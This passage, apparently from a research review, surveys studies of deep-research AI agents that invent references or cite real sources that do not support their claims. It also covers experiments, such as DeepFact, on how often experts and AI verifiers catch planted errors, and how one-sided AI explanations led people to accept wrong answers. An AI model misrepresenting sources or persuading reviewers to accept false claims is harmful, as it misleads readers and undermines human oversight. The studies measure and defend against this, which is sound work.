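Some evaluations count the two problems together. *Deep Research Agents*, a March 2026 viewpoint article by Wong, Ong and colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes a 2025 test by Keplinger and colleagues in which five deep-research systems each wrote a review of dermatology literature. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent were identifiable, and about 70% were completely correct. For Google's and Perplexity's agents, 47% to 50% of references had fake authors or titles. That is far above the 13.3% for Google's web addresses, but the higher figure could include real papers listed with fake authors.

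Wong and colleagues also tried one query, on markers that predict how patients respond to cancer immunotherapy. They checked every citation in the output of OpenAI's agent against the original and found no errors. They think the latest models have largely stopped blatantly fabricating references but still make subtler mistakes. One query and a few tests from 2025 are weak evidence for this view, but larger tests of newer models mostly support it.

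### Repairing the references

Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line link checker that a model can call while writing an answer. It labels each address as live, dead, likely fabricated or unknown. The model can then drop or replace a bad link and check again. The researchers tested this process with three models on 435 questions.

| Model | Failed links before | Failed links after | Links labelled unknown |
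|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the improvement. Elsewhere it lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links with the tool as dead and another 1.8% as likely fabricated, for a total of 2.4%, which is still a large fall from 16.0%. The unknown links are less worrying than they look, because many sites block automated visitors. Of 600 such links opened in a real browser, 89% led to working sites.

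GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged. Some fabricated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in the model's final answers didn't work.

Developers can have ordinary software, rather than the model, compare the finished report with a log of what the agent retrieved. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for the earth sciences, describes a literature review in which 7 of 21 cited DOIs had never appeared in the agent's search results. The developers now check every DOI against the sources the agent demonstrably retrieved. This is stricter than checking that a DOI exists, because it also catches real papers that the model remembered from training but never looked up.

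Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches a paper's official record, which the model then uses to correct wrong details in its own entry. The share of completely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The same tool supplied much of the answer key, so the test probably overstates the tool's benefit somewhat. The gain was larger when the model finished searching before it saw the official record than when it did both at once. Doing both at once also introduced more new errors, at a rate of 4.8% compared with 0.8%.

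All these repairs leave the sentence in the report unchanged. A fabricated link gives a careful reader a reason to doubt the claim beside it. If the model replaces the link with a working one, the reader loses that warning, and the claim may be as baseless as before. Rao and colleagues tested whether the final links worked, but not whether the pages supported the claims.

### Models released since mid-2026

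The strongest recent models almost never invented sources in the one large test that covers them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put 500 questions from Thai court cases to 33 models and checked every statute section they cited against a database of Thai law. When the models answered without search, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Carbon invented three of 3,995.

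Weak models did far worse. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, invented 53% of the citations it gave from memory. With a search tool, the rate fell to zero or nearly zero for all 13 proprietary models, but it stayed as high as 24% for some small models that rarely or never used the tool.

Statutes are in one respect an easier test than web addresses, which almost always fail when a model guesses them. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code has more than 1,400 numbered sections, so a guessed section number will often be real.

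Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the top models in the Thai test, declined 52.1% of requests for references because it could not supply reliable details. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the references. Declining was honest in those cases, but the model also answered many requests it should have declined.

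More computation seems to help models suggest verifiable references. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 suggested 20 references for each of 1,000 published papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. More of the references were verifiable at high effort.

Hell and colleagues repeated one of their physics searches in July 2026 with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were correct in every detail. With so few references, the true error rate could still be around 7%. None of these newer tests repeats the count of web addresses in long reports, so it is uncertain how often the latest deep-research agents invent links. The evidence suggests that the best systems' error rates are now lower than the 2025 rates.

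### What a working link leaves open

Fabricated links are the easiest errors in a report to find and repair. A program can check each link with just a web request and an archive lookup, without an expert or a second AI model, and it can test all 113 links in a report before anyone reads it. For this kind of error, the premise that checkers recognise a bad answer can be nearly true.

But the program doesn't check whether the page supports the claim. The ferry company's link to the coating trial would pass, even though the report misstates the result. In the Thai test, nearly all the sections that the best models cited with search existed, but the court had relied on only 39% to 61% of them. Some of the others were related law that did little harm to the answer, but checking that a section exists doesn't separate those from mistakes. In the dermatology test, more than half of the cited statements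 from OpenAI's agent contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresented the source, even though about 95% of its references were identifiable.

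## Citation audits: real sources that do not support the claim

An unsupported citation can be hard to spot even when the link works. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from OpenAI's deep-research agent, which was writing about AI models that turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The agent credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025) and others" with a training method that rewards a model when its SQL returns the correct answer. The linked paper describes a reward scheme of this kind, but none of its authors is named Kulkarni. A researcher of that name had written another paper on the subject, which the report did not cite. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent was trained on that paper and confused the two.

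A reader who opened the link would find a real paper on the right subject. They would have to compare its author list with the sentence that cites it to notice the error.

### How often the page supports the sentence

Onweller and colleagues measured how common unsupported citations are in reports by 14 models. Each model answered questions from two existing benchmarks as a research agent with web search. Software split every report into sentences, matched the sentences to their links and fetched the linked pages. If a passage had a single link at its end, the software applied that link to all the uncited sentences before it.

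The software checked whether each citation's link opened, and an AI model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
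| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39–77% for whether the source supported the claim, so a glance at the linked page is a poor check. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open-weight models produced a report with valid citations for only 17–40% of the questions.

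### How far to trust these figures

The study's design may understate how often cited pages supported the claims. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the sentence, if the page did not contain the stated facts, or if the judge was uncertain. A page that gives a fuel saving of 4% where the report gives 9% therefore counts the same as a page that leaves out one date. The published scores do not separate contradictions from omissions, so they do not show how many sentences their own sources contradicted.

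The judge may also have missed evidence in the cited pages. For the relevance test, it received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. It is unclear whether the support test had the same limit. Onweller and colleagues mention it only for relevance, but their pseudocode passes the same fetched text to both tests. If the support test did have the limit, the judge would have failed any sentence whose evidence came later, such as a figure on page 12 of a trial report.

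They calibrated the judge by reviewing 50–100 of its decisions, but they do not give the rate at which people agreed with it. That rate matters because a strict judge can make a good system look much worse than it is. Let *p* be the true share of citations that are supported, *a* the share of those that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported citations that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate is then

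*ap + b(1 − p)*

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 85% of supported citations and 5% of unsupported ones. A system with 80% of its citations supported would score 69%, and one with 40% supported would score 37%. The judge's errors lower the better system's score more, so they would also shrink the differences between models.

The sample may also be smaller than it seems. The paper reports 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth. For example, 25 out of 30 is 83.3%, and no whole number out of 130 gives that figure. Each model's score probably comes from about 30 questions. That is enough to separate 77% from 39%, but small differences between models mean little.

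### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research an agent could do before writing its report. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at seven limits, from 2 to 150 tool calls.

GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10. It stayed between 35% and 43% for limits of 30 to 100, then fell to 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell less, from 80% to 58%, mostly by 50 calls. Throughout, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic. The authors conclude that the agents still found suitable pages but had more trouble keeping the facts straight as the pages accumulated.

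GPT-5.4's decline is too large to dismiss as chance, but its exact shape is uncertain. The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, and some of the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 could have come from as few as 39 to 49 citations. With 47 citations, a measured rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 54% in the main comparison, lower than at any limit in this experiment, so the questions or settings probably differed.

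The trend has other possible explanations. Longer research may lead an agent to longer documents, which would lower its score if the judge saw only the beginning of each. It may also lead to longer passages with one link at the end, and the software would then test that link against more sentences. Rerunning the experiment with full pages and only explicit citations would show how much of the decline remains.

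### Why other audits give different rates

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audited commercial products in August 2025 by entering 303 questions on the products' public websites. The audit checked every statement in an answer against every source the product listed, including sources the statement did not cite.

This produces two grids of ones and zeros. In the citation grid, *Cᵢⱼ* is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*. In the support grid, *Fᵢⱼ* is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Two of the study's measures follow directly:

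*citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ*

*citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ / Σ Fᵢⱼ*

Accuracy is the share of citations that lead to a supporting page. Thoroughness is the share of possible supporting links that a product gave, counting only links to sources on its own list.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|---|
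| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

The study's summary gives an accuracy range of 40–80%. The low end seems to come from Gemini, whose accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text.

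The last column needs more caution than the others. The judge classed 87.5% of GPT-5's statements as relevant, and the 12.5% listed as unsupported is exactly the remainder. The figures for another You.com mode, 37.15% and 62.85%, also add up to 100%, so the table may contain the wrong quantity. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. If almost none of its relevant statements had support, most of its accurate citations must have been in sentences the judge considered filler.

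The accuracy figures in *DeepTRACE* measure something different from the support rates of Onweller and colleagues, although the two look similar. Suppose a four-sentence paragraph in the ferry company's report ends with one link, and the linked page supports only the last sentence. *DeepTRACE* counts one citation, which is accurate, and scores the paragraph 100%. Onweller and colleagues' software applies the link to all four sentences and scores it 25%.

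Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also excluded the roughly 15% of sources that their software could not open. Their judge read the full text of the other pages, so truncated text cannot explain the unsupported citations it found. On 100 examples, its decisions correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

The two studies also tested different kinds of system, and a finished product may cite much better than the model inside it. In July 2025, Li and colleagues compared literature surveys written by OpenAI's deep-research agent and by its underlying model, o3. The product's cited statements matched their sources 79% of the time, compared with 31% for o3 with ordinary search tools and a limit of five tool calls. A support rate for a model in a researcher's own agent may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for the product a reader uses.

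Even a match rate near 80% leaves many faulty citations in a long report. OpenAI's reports in that test averaged 88 cited statements, so about 19 in each did not match their source. Google's agent had a match rate of 73% on 96 cited statements, so about 26 did not match.

### Where the errors start

Hirsch and colleagues investigated how unsupported sentences get into reports by three leading open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In these systems, several agents pass material along a chain. The researchers compared each unsupported sentence in a final report with the material the last agent had received. If the error was already in that material, they repeated the comparison for the agent that had supplied it, and continued back until they found the agent that had introduced the error.

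They sorted the errors into four types.

| Error type | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's material does not fully support the sentence | A precise statistic attached to a source that does not contain it |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on material that reached the agent without a citation | A claim about AI in investing, taken from an uncited research note |
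| Uncited output | The material had a citation, but the agent dropped it | A statement from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, with no link to the letter |
| Insufficient citations | The agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others | A press release cited for PwC's $1 billion AI investment and for its share of the firm's income, which the release does not give |

One of their examples follows a sentence through AI-Q's whole chain. The sentence was about a new US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon. The searcher summarized several pages and wrote that the office would share tracking data with NASA and other partners and put it into joint databases. None of the pages mentioned these commitments.

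The researcher repeated the claim about databases in its notes and attached two of the links that came with the summary. The orchestrator then wrote in the final report that the Space Force planned to put tracking data into shared databases, and cited three real articles about the right office. Both agents had reported their material faithfully, but the plan they passed on was invented.

Rewriting can also make an error harder to find. In another example, a researcher invented a procedure for resizing a computer cluster on a schedule in Google's cloud service, including commands that do not exist. The orchestrator turned this into a general statement that the service could manage such schedules. An engineer would have discovered the error by trying to run the commands, but the rewrite removed them.

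### Summarising one document and combining many

The agents made far fewer errors when they worked on one document at a time. In MS-Agent, a small model that summarised single pages made mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences. The reporter, which combined many notes into a draft, made mistakes in 61.6%, even though it ran on a stronger model. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages had a fault, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in summaries of several pages.

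Model quality matters too. TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout, and its single-page summaries had errors in 14.9% of sentences. Hirsch and colleagues did not run one system with different models in the same role, so they cannot say how much each factor contributes. Still, the MS-Agent result is hard to explain by model strength alone, because the weaker model did better at the simpler task.

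In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were attributed to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher. This is partly because much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also attributes each error to the last agent that made a mistake. If a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method would attribute the error to the orchestrator. It therefore probably undercounts mistakes made earlier in the chain.

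In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, and the cited sources supported only 7.1% of the claims that needed a citation. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a common measure of overall quality, which makes the measure a poor guide to whether citations are sound.

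Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the cited pages. The other instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, either fix raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to about 70%.

The five-point gain could be partly or wholly chance, since the standard errors were three to four points. About 30% of the claims still lacked support. The instruction did change the kind of mistake the orchestrator made. Dropped citations fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation problems as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%. The orchestrator apparently added more links but didn't always choose enough of the right ones.

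An AI judge made all these classifications, and its labels matched people's on 76% of 50 sentences. The large difference between single-page and combined summaries should hold despite this error rate, but small differences between agents may not.

### Newer systems

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent systems on 40 questions. It scored each report out of 100 for evidence, which covers both the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86, Kimi Researcher with Kimi K3 scored 77, Claude Research with Claude Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.

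These scores can't show whether unsupported citations have become rarer since 2025. They combine ratings of single reports with comparisons between reports, so a score of 86 does not mean that 86% of citations were sound. The checker also opened sources only for selected claims. In the evidence category, the checker and a human reviewer preferred the same report in 59% of 80 pairs, the lowest agreement for any category. The differences between systems are large, but their order is less certain than the scores suggest.

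At least one recent system still cited a real study that did not support its claim. In a report about removing alcohol from wine, Gemini described a machine called a spinning cone column and gave temperatures for its two stages, but the cited study was about GoLo, a different process with no moving parts and different operating conditions. The judge gave the report 4 out of 5 for evidence before anyone opened the source, and lowered the score to 3 afterwards.

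The benchmark's automatic system agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs, with or without the results of the source checks. Wu and colleagues also found that the checker made errors, sometimes lowering a score because it could not open a source.

### "Supported by its source" and "true"

The checker in *CompareDR* gives two verdicts on a claim. It uses only the pages the report cited to judge whether the citation supports the claim, even if it finds evidence elsewhere. It can use anything it finds to judge whether the claim is factually correct.

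Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. The report on PwC gave the investment as a share of the firm's income, but the press release it cited did not include that figure. The agent had read the figure in another document, so the claim may still have been true despite the inadequate citation. The ferry company's claim could be false even if its source gave the 9% saving, because the coating may not have caused it.

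A support rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half the claims are false. But even a true claim is much harder to check when its citation does not support it, because readers cannot confirm it by opening the cited page and must either search for evidence themselves or accept the claim on trust.

Li and colleagues checked whether cited statements were supported by their sources and whether uncited statements were true. In reports by OpenAI's agent, 79% of the cited statements matched their sources, while 96% of the uncited statements were judged correct. This does not show that uncited statements are more reliable, because the two tests differed. The judge had to find support for each cited statement on the page it cited. For uncited statements, two Gemini models searched the web and voted on whether each was true. They could accept evidence from any page, and they could also both make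 the same mistake.

The AI verifier DeepFact uses evidence beyond the cited sources to judge whether a claim is true. A citation audit checks only whether the cited source supports the claim, so it misses some faults.

### Uncited claims, wrong sources and omissions

An audit that starts from links skips every sentence without one. In the reports that Li and colleagues collected from OpenAI's agent, about 31% of the factual statements they counted had no citation. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, recover some of these by tracing a sentence back to earlier sentences on which it depends. If *C(s)* is the set of sources that sentence *s* cites, and *R(s)* is the set of earlier sentences that it relies on, the checker looks in

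*V(s) = C(s) ∪ ⋃ C(k), for every k in R(s)*

Their example begins with a cited sentence about solar cells reaching 45% efficiency in the laboratory. The next sentence attributes this to layers of different materials, and a later one predicts that solar farms will need less land. Both can inherit the original citation, and the checker tests whether that source supports them. Another sentence states that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The checker leaves this claim out of the test because nothing earlier in the report provides a source for it, although a reader might think this claim most needs checking.

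Agents also repeat errors from their sources, and a citation audit misses these errors because the source does support the claim. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that exposes research agents to misleading evidence, GPT-5.4 went along with a false claim 84.0% of the time when it appeared in a trade publication's review, and still did so 54.3% of the time when it appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post. The agent gave some weight to the kind of source.

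The agent also searched less when it came across the false claims, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, even though it usually came across some truthful evidence too. A report written this way could have accurate citations throughout and still reach the wrong answer.

Omissions are harder still to measure, because someone has to decide what the report should have contained. Li and colleagues used published expert surveys as their standard and found that the agents' reports included only 3–4% of the surveys' references. This figure overstates the problem, because the surveys averaged 153 references and an OpenAI report with about ten could not have included more than about 6% of them. A good short report might also choose different papers.

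The coverage scores in *DRBench Pro* don't depend on which papers a report cites. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered 49% of the expected material, Perplexity's agent 46% and Qwen's 35%. All three scored lower for breadth than for depth (46% and 54% for OpenAI's agent).

Missing arguments can matter as much as missing facts. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 168 questions about public debates and called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the position in the question. The five products in the table above gave one-sided answers 55% to 95% of the time. For example, GPT-5 deep research gave mainly arguments for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mainly arguments against a ban when asked why it should not be.

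The wording of these questions encouraged a one-sided answer, so the rates may be lower for neutral questions. But people often ask for advice this way, especially when they already lean towards a decision. Someone who checked every citation in the first bottled-water report could find them all accurate without learning the main arguments against a ban.

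## Experiments on whether experts can find the errors

The safety argument assumes that people who examine a bad answer will recognise that it is bad. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeepFact* by hiding claims with known answers in deep-research reports and asking specialists to check them. Such a test can measure the catch rate, the share of examined wrong claims that the checker recognises as wrong.

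### Planting errors in research reports

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Agents from OpenAI and Google and an open-source system wrote reports on the questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test used 15 reports, which implies there were only five students. The students earned about $30 an hour and knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

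The students judged about 40 sentences per report. Software picked the sentences, favouring those central to the report's argument and those that an AI model had flagged as doubtful. A sentence counted as supported only if the wider literature backed every part of it. It counted as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or was inconclusive.

Of the 621 sentences, 143 were hidden tests. In 120 of these, the researchers had altered a real sentence to make it wrong. In one, they changed the share of bacterial cells in typical farmed or polluted soil that carry a certain kind of antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In another, they changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. In a third, they swapped two studies' authors. The other 23 test sentences were supported. Each made a narrow claim, such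 as a single statistic, that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source.

The researchers aimed for four unsupported test sentences to every supported one because errors were easier to certify. To certify an error, they only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong, whereas certifying a broad sentence as right would have required the same difficult checking the experiment was meant to measure. About a month after the main work, they showed the students the test sentences and explained how they had made them. The students agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers, so a faulty answer key can't explain the results.

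### What the specialists caught on their own

Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the test sentences correctly (87 of 143), although they reported high confidence. Someone who marked every sentence "unsupported" without reading it would have scored 84%. That strategy is useless in practice because it rejects every report, but the comparison shows that the students' result is weaker than it appears.

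The paper gives only this combined score, but the totals limit what the catch rate could be. If all 56 of the students' mistakes were altered sentences that they accepted, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If they instead wrongly rejected all 23 supported sentences, they missed only 33 errors and caught 73%. The true figure is probably nearer 53%, because the supported sentences were narrow and fairly easy to confirm.

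In the final verdicts, 27% of the sentences that nobody had altered were also unsupported. One report credited a 2024 trial called PILLAR with finding that 75% of US participants preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the press release cited for the figure did not mention it. The rate across whole reports is probably lower, because the software was designed to pick doubtful sentences.

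Senior researchers might have done better than students. Huang and colleagues chose students because professors in their pilot work often knew the field well but were less familiar with fine details in recent papers. They give no scores for the professors, so this is only an impression. In a similar test described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), practising physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients also did badly, catching only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

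Planted errors may differ from the errors that matter most to readers. For example, someone who misses two swapped author names in a report on soil bacteria still learns the right facts about the bacteria. The score doesn't distinguish such slips from errors that would change a decision.

### Judging a verifier's evidence

In the second stage, the students worked with an AI verifier, a system that searches for evidence on a claim and gives a verdict with reasons. When the verifier's verdict differed from the one on record, the student compared the reasons for each and adopted the verifier's verdict if its evidence was stronger. The next round started from the updated record and used a different verifier. Huang and colleagues call this Audit-then-Score, because they score a verifier only after an expert has settled the disagreements. They did not tell the students how good each verifier was,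 and warned them that both people and verifiers made mistakes.

| Round | Verifier | Accuracy on test sentences | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85–86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

By the end only 13 of the 143 verdicts were wrong, which puts the final catch rate at 89% or higher.

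The paper also breaks down how verdicts changed when students saw a verifier's work. It doesn't specify the round, but the totals match the rise from 60.8% to 80.4% in round 1. The breakdown below is converted from percentages to sentences.

| Student's first verdict | Verifier's verdict | Sentences | Student's verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 corrected, 8 still wrong |
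| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 still right, 4 now wrong |
| Right | Right | 64 | All still right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | All still wrong |

Students accepted the verifier's verdict 80% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, but only 17% of the time when they were right and it was wrong, so they were clearly not just copying it. The verifier was right on 104 of the 143 sentences, so a student who always copied it would have scored 73%.

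In this round, the students corrected none of the 16 errors they shared with the verifier. The procedure sends a sentence back to the expert only when the verifier disagrees, so the students were not asked to recheck these, though they might have found some of the errors if they had been. Only 13 wrong verdicts remained at the end, so at least three of the 16 must have been corrected after later verifiers objected.

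### How much of the gain came from the verifier

The students saw the same sentences up to four times, and no comparison group reviewed them again without AI. *EduPanel* (2026) has the same weakness. It had experts rate teaching videos first alone and then with AI help, and it acknowledges that practice could explain some of the improvement.

Practice can improve checkers' accuracy a good deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked sentences written by Google's Gemini. The accuracy of people working without AI rose from 75.1% in the first wave of the experiment to 82.7% in the third.

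The pattern of corrections in *DeepFact* doesn't settle the question. A student who ignored the verifier, researched each disputed sentence again and got about 80% of them right would have produced nearly the same table. That would be a large improvement on the 60.8% accuracy of the first attempt, so the evidence probably did help. But knowing which verdicts are disputed is also useful, because a checker then knows where to spend time. A fair comparison would need a second group of students who learned which of their verdicts the verifier disputed but did not see its evidence.

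Huang and colleagues also used a stronger verifier in each round, so it is unclear how much of the last improvement came from GPT-5 rather than from a fourth check. They estimate that round 3 improved on round 2 by 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9. That calculation treats the 15 reports as independent, but each student apparently checked three of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

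They did test how the amount of auditing affects accuracy, by replaying the data as if experts had settled only a random share of the disagreements. By round 3, accuracy reached 76.2% with a quarter settled in each round and 89.5% with three quarters settled, which was almost as high as with all of them settled.

### The verifier's accuracy, and what checking cost

The team's verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them, then queries each document with detailed questions before giving a verdict. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with the final verdicts on 83.4% of sentences, at about $1.16 a claim. With GPT-5, it agreed on 87.2%. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 a claim, but agreement fell to 76.3%. Older fact-checking tools, which mostly compare claims with short search snippets, agreed on only 52.5%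 to 58.5%.

These scores probably overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because its output helped shape the labels used to score it. Its GPT-5 version was the last verifier whose objections the students considered, and any error it shared with the students counts as a correct answer. Even without correcting for this, its published precision and recall imply that it caught only about three quarters of the unsupported sentences with GPT-4.1 and about four fifths with GPT-5. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current one would probably do better.

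One of the verifier's mistakes involved a report that cited a paper for the claim that researchers were training special models to grade long texts. The verifier accepted the claim because the paper did describe an earlier study that way. A human checked the earlier study and found that it had used existing models as judges rather than training special ones.

The human work was far more expensive. Experts spent more than 400 hours building the full set of 944 claims, including 323 in computer science that the team's own annotators checked. That averages about 25 minutes a claim over all rounds, or roughly $13 at the students' rate of pay. A difficult claim could take hours, and a report can contain hundreds of claims.

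### Showing people evidence or telling them the verdict

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check AI answers. They gave 162 members of the public answers that an AI model had extracted from short articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation.

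| Aid | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be chance, but they hide a large difference in what people caught. The last column follows from the others. If *q* is the share of answers that are wrong, *r* the accuracy and *a* the share accepted, then

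*share of wrong answers caught = (r − a + q) / 2q*

People who read the AI explanations accepted nearly every correct answer, which kept their accuracy up, but also about 60% of the wrong ones. They were no less confident than the other groups. The harm came mostly from answers that summarised something, such as a study's main finding, or listed several things. These answers are more like the sentences in a research report than a place name is.

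The explanations were unusually one-sided because the researchers had asked the model to justify whatever answer it received, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer, when the same model had written both the answer and the explanation. A more critical explanation might do less damage. But a report that gives plausible reasons for its own claims puts its reader in a similar position to the third group.

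Jain and colleagues found much the same with a verifier designed to be accurate. They focused on 280 sentences on which the verifier had low confidence. Of the nine forms of help they tried, only showing people search results and selected quotations, with no verdict, clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. This helped when the verifier's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the verifier's reasoning and verdict, they did even better on the sentences it had right, but significantly worse than unaided people on the ones it had wrong.

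Once the crowdworkers had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the full output with its confidence score made them less accurate than they were when working alone. Help that suits beginners may therefore be wrong for experts. *DeepFact*'s students saw the verifier's verdicts as well as evidence, but wrong verdicts misled them fairly rarely. These students were specialists, and they had given their own verdicts before seeing the verifier's. Earlier research suggests that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance.

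### Trials with longer documents

The trial most similar to checking a long report involved court paperwork. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, randomly assigned 66 law students to check case files with or without an AI assistant. The files averaged about 55 pages. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict, an explanation and quotations that the student could view highlighted in the original file. Ordinary software had confirmed that the quoted words appeared in the file.

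Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time. In total across the requirements, they caught about 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for students without it. Most of that gain came from one requirement, that creditors must not ask for more than they originally claimed. The assistant misled some students, but they caught most of its mistakes.

This is a better result for AI verdicts than either of the experiments with short answers, and the random assignment means practice can't explain it. But the task was much easier to check than a research report. Students had a list of seven requirements, and everything they needed was in one file. They could confirm that a signed declaration was missing by going through 55 pages, whereas readers of a research report can't find out what it omits by going through the report.

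*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tried to make an agent's search easier to inspect. In 96 web tasks, only a quarter of the agent's steps were found to matter for checking its answer. The tool picks out the important pages and restores them as the agent saw them, with its filters and search terms in place, so a user can notice, for example, that the agent searched the wrong city. Fourteen participants finished faster and reported less effort with the tool. The speed comparison covered only tasks they completed correctly, so it gives little evidence about how many errors they would miss. The tool also missed about 14% of the pages that mattered.

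### Errors that the person and the verifier share

The figures from round 1 of *DeepFact* show how an expert and a verifier combine. Let *u* be the chance that a wrong expert accepts a right verdict, and *m* the chance that a right expert accepts a wrong one. Then

*accuracy together = P(both right) + (1 − m) · P(only expert right) + u · P(only verifier right)*

With *u* at 80% and *m* at 17%, this gives the 80.4% that the students achieved. Experts who judged every dispute perfectly would have reached 88.8%, because the remaining 11.2% were shared errors, which settling disputes could not correct.

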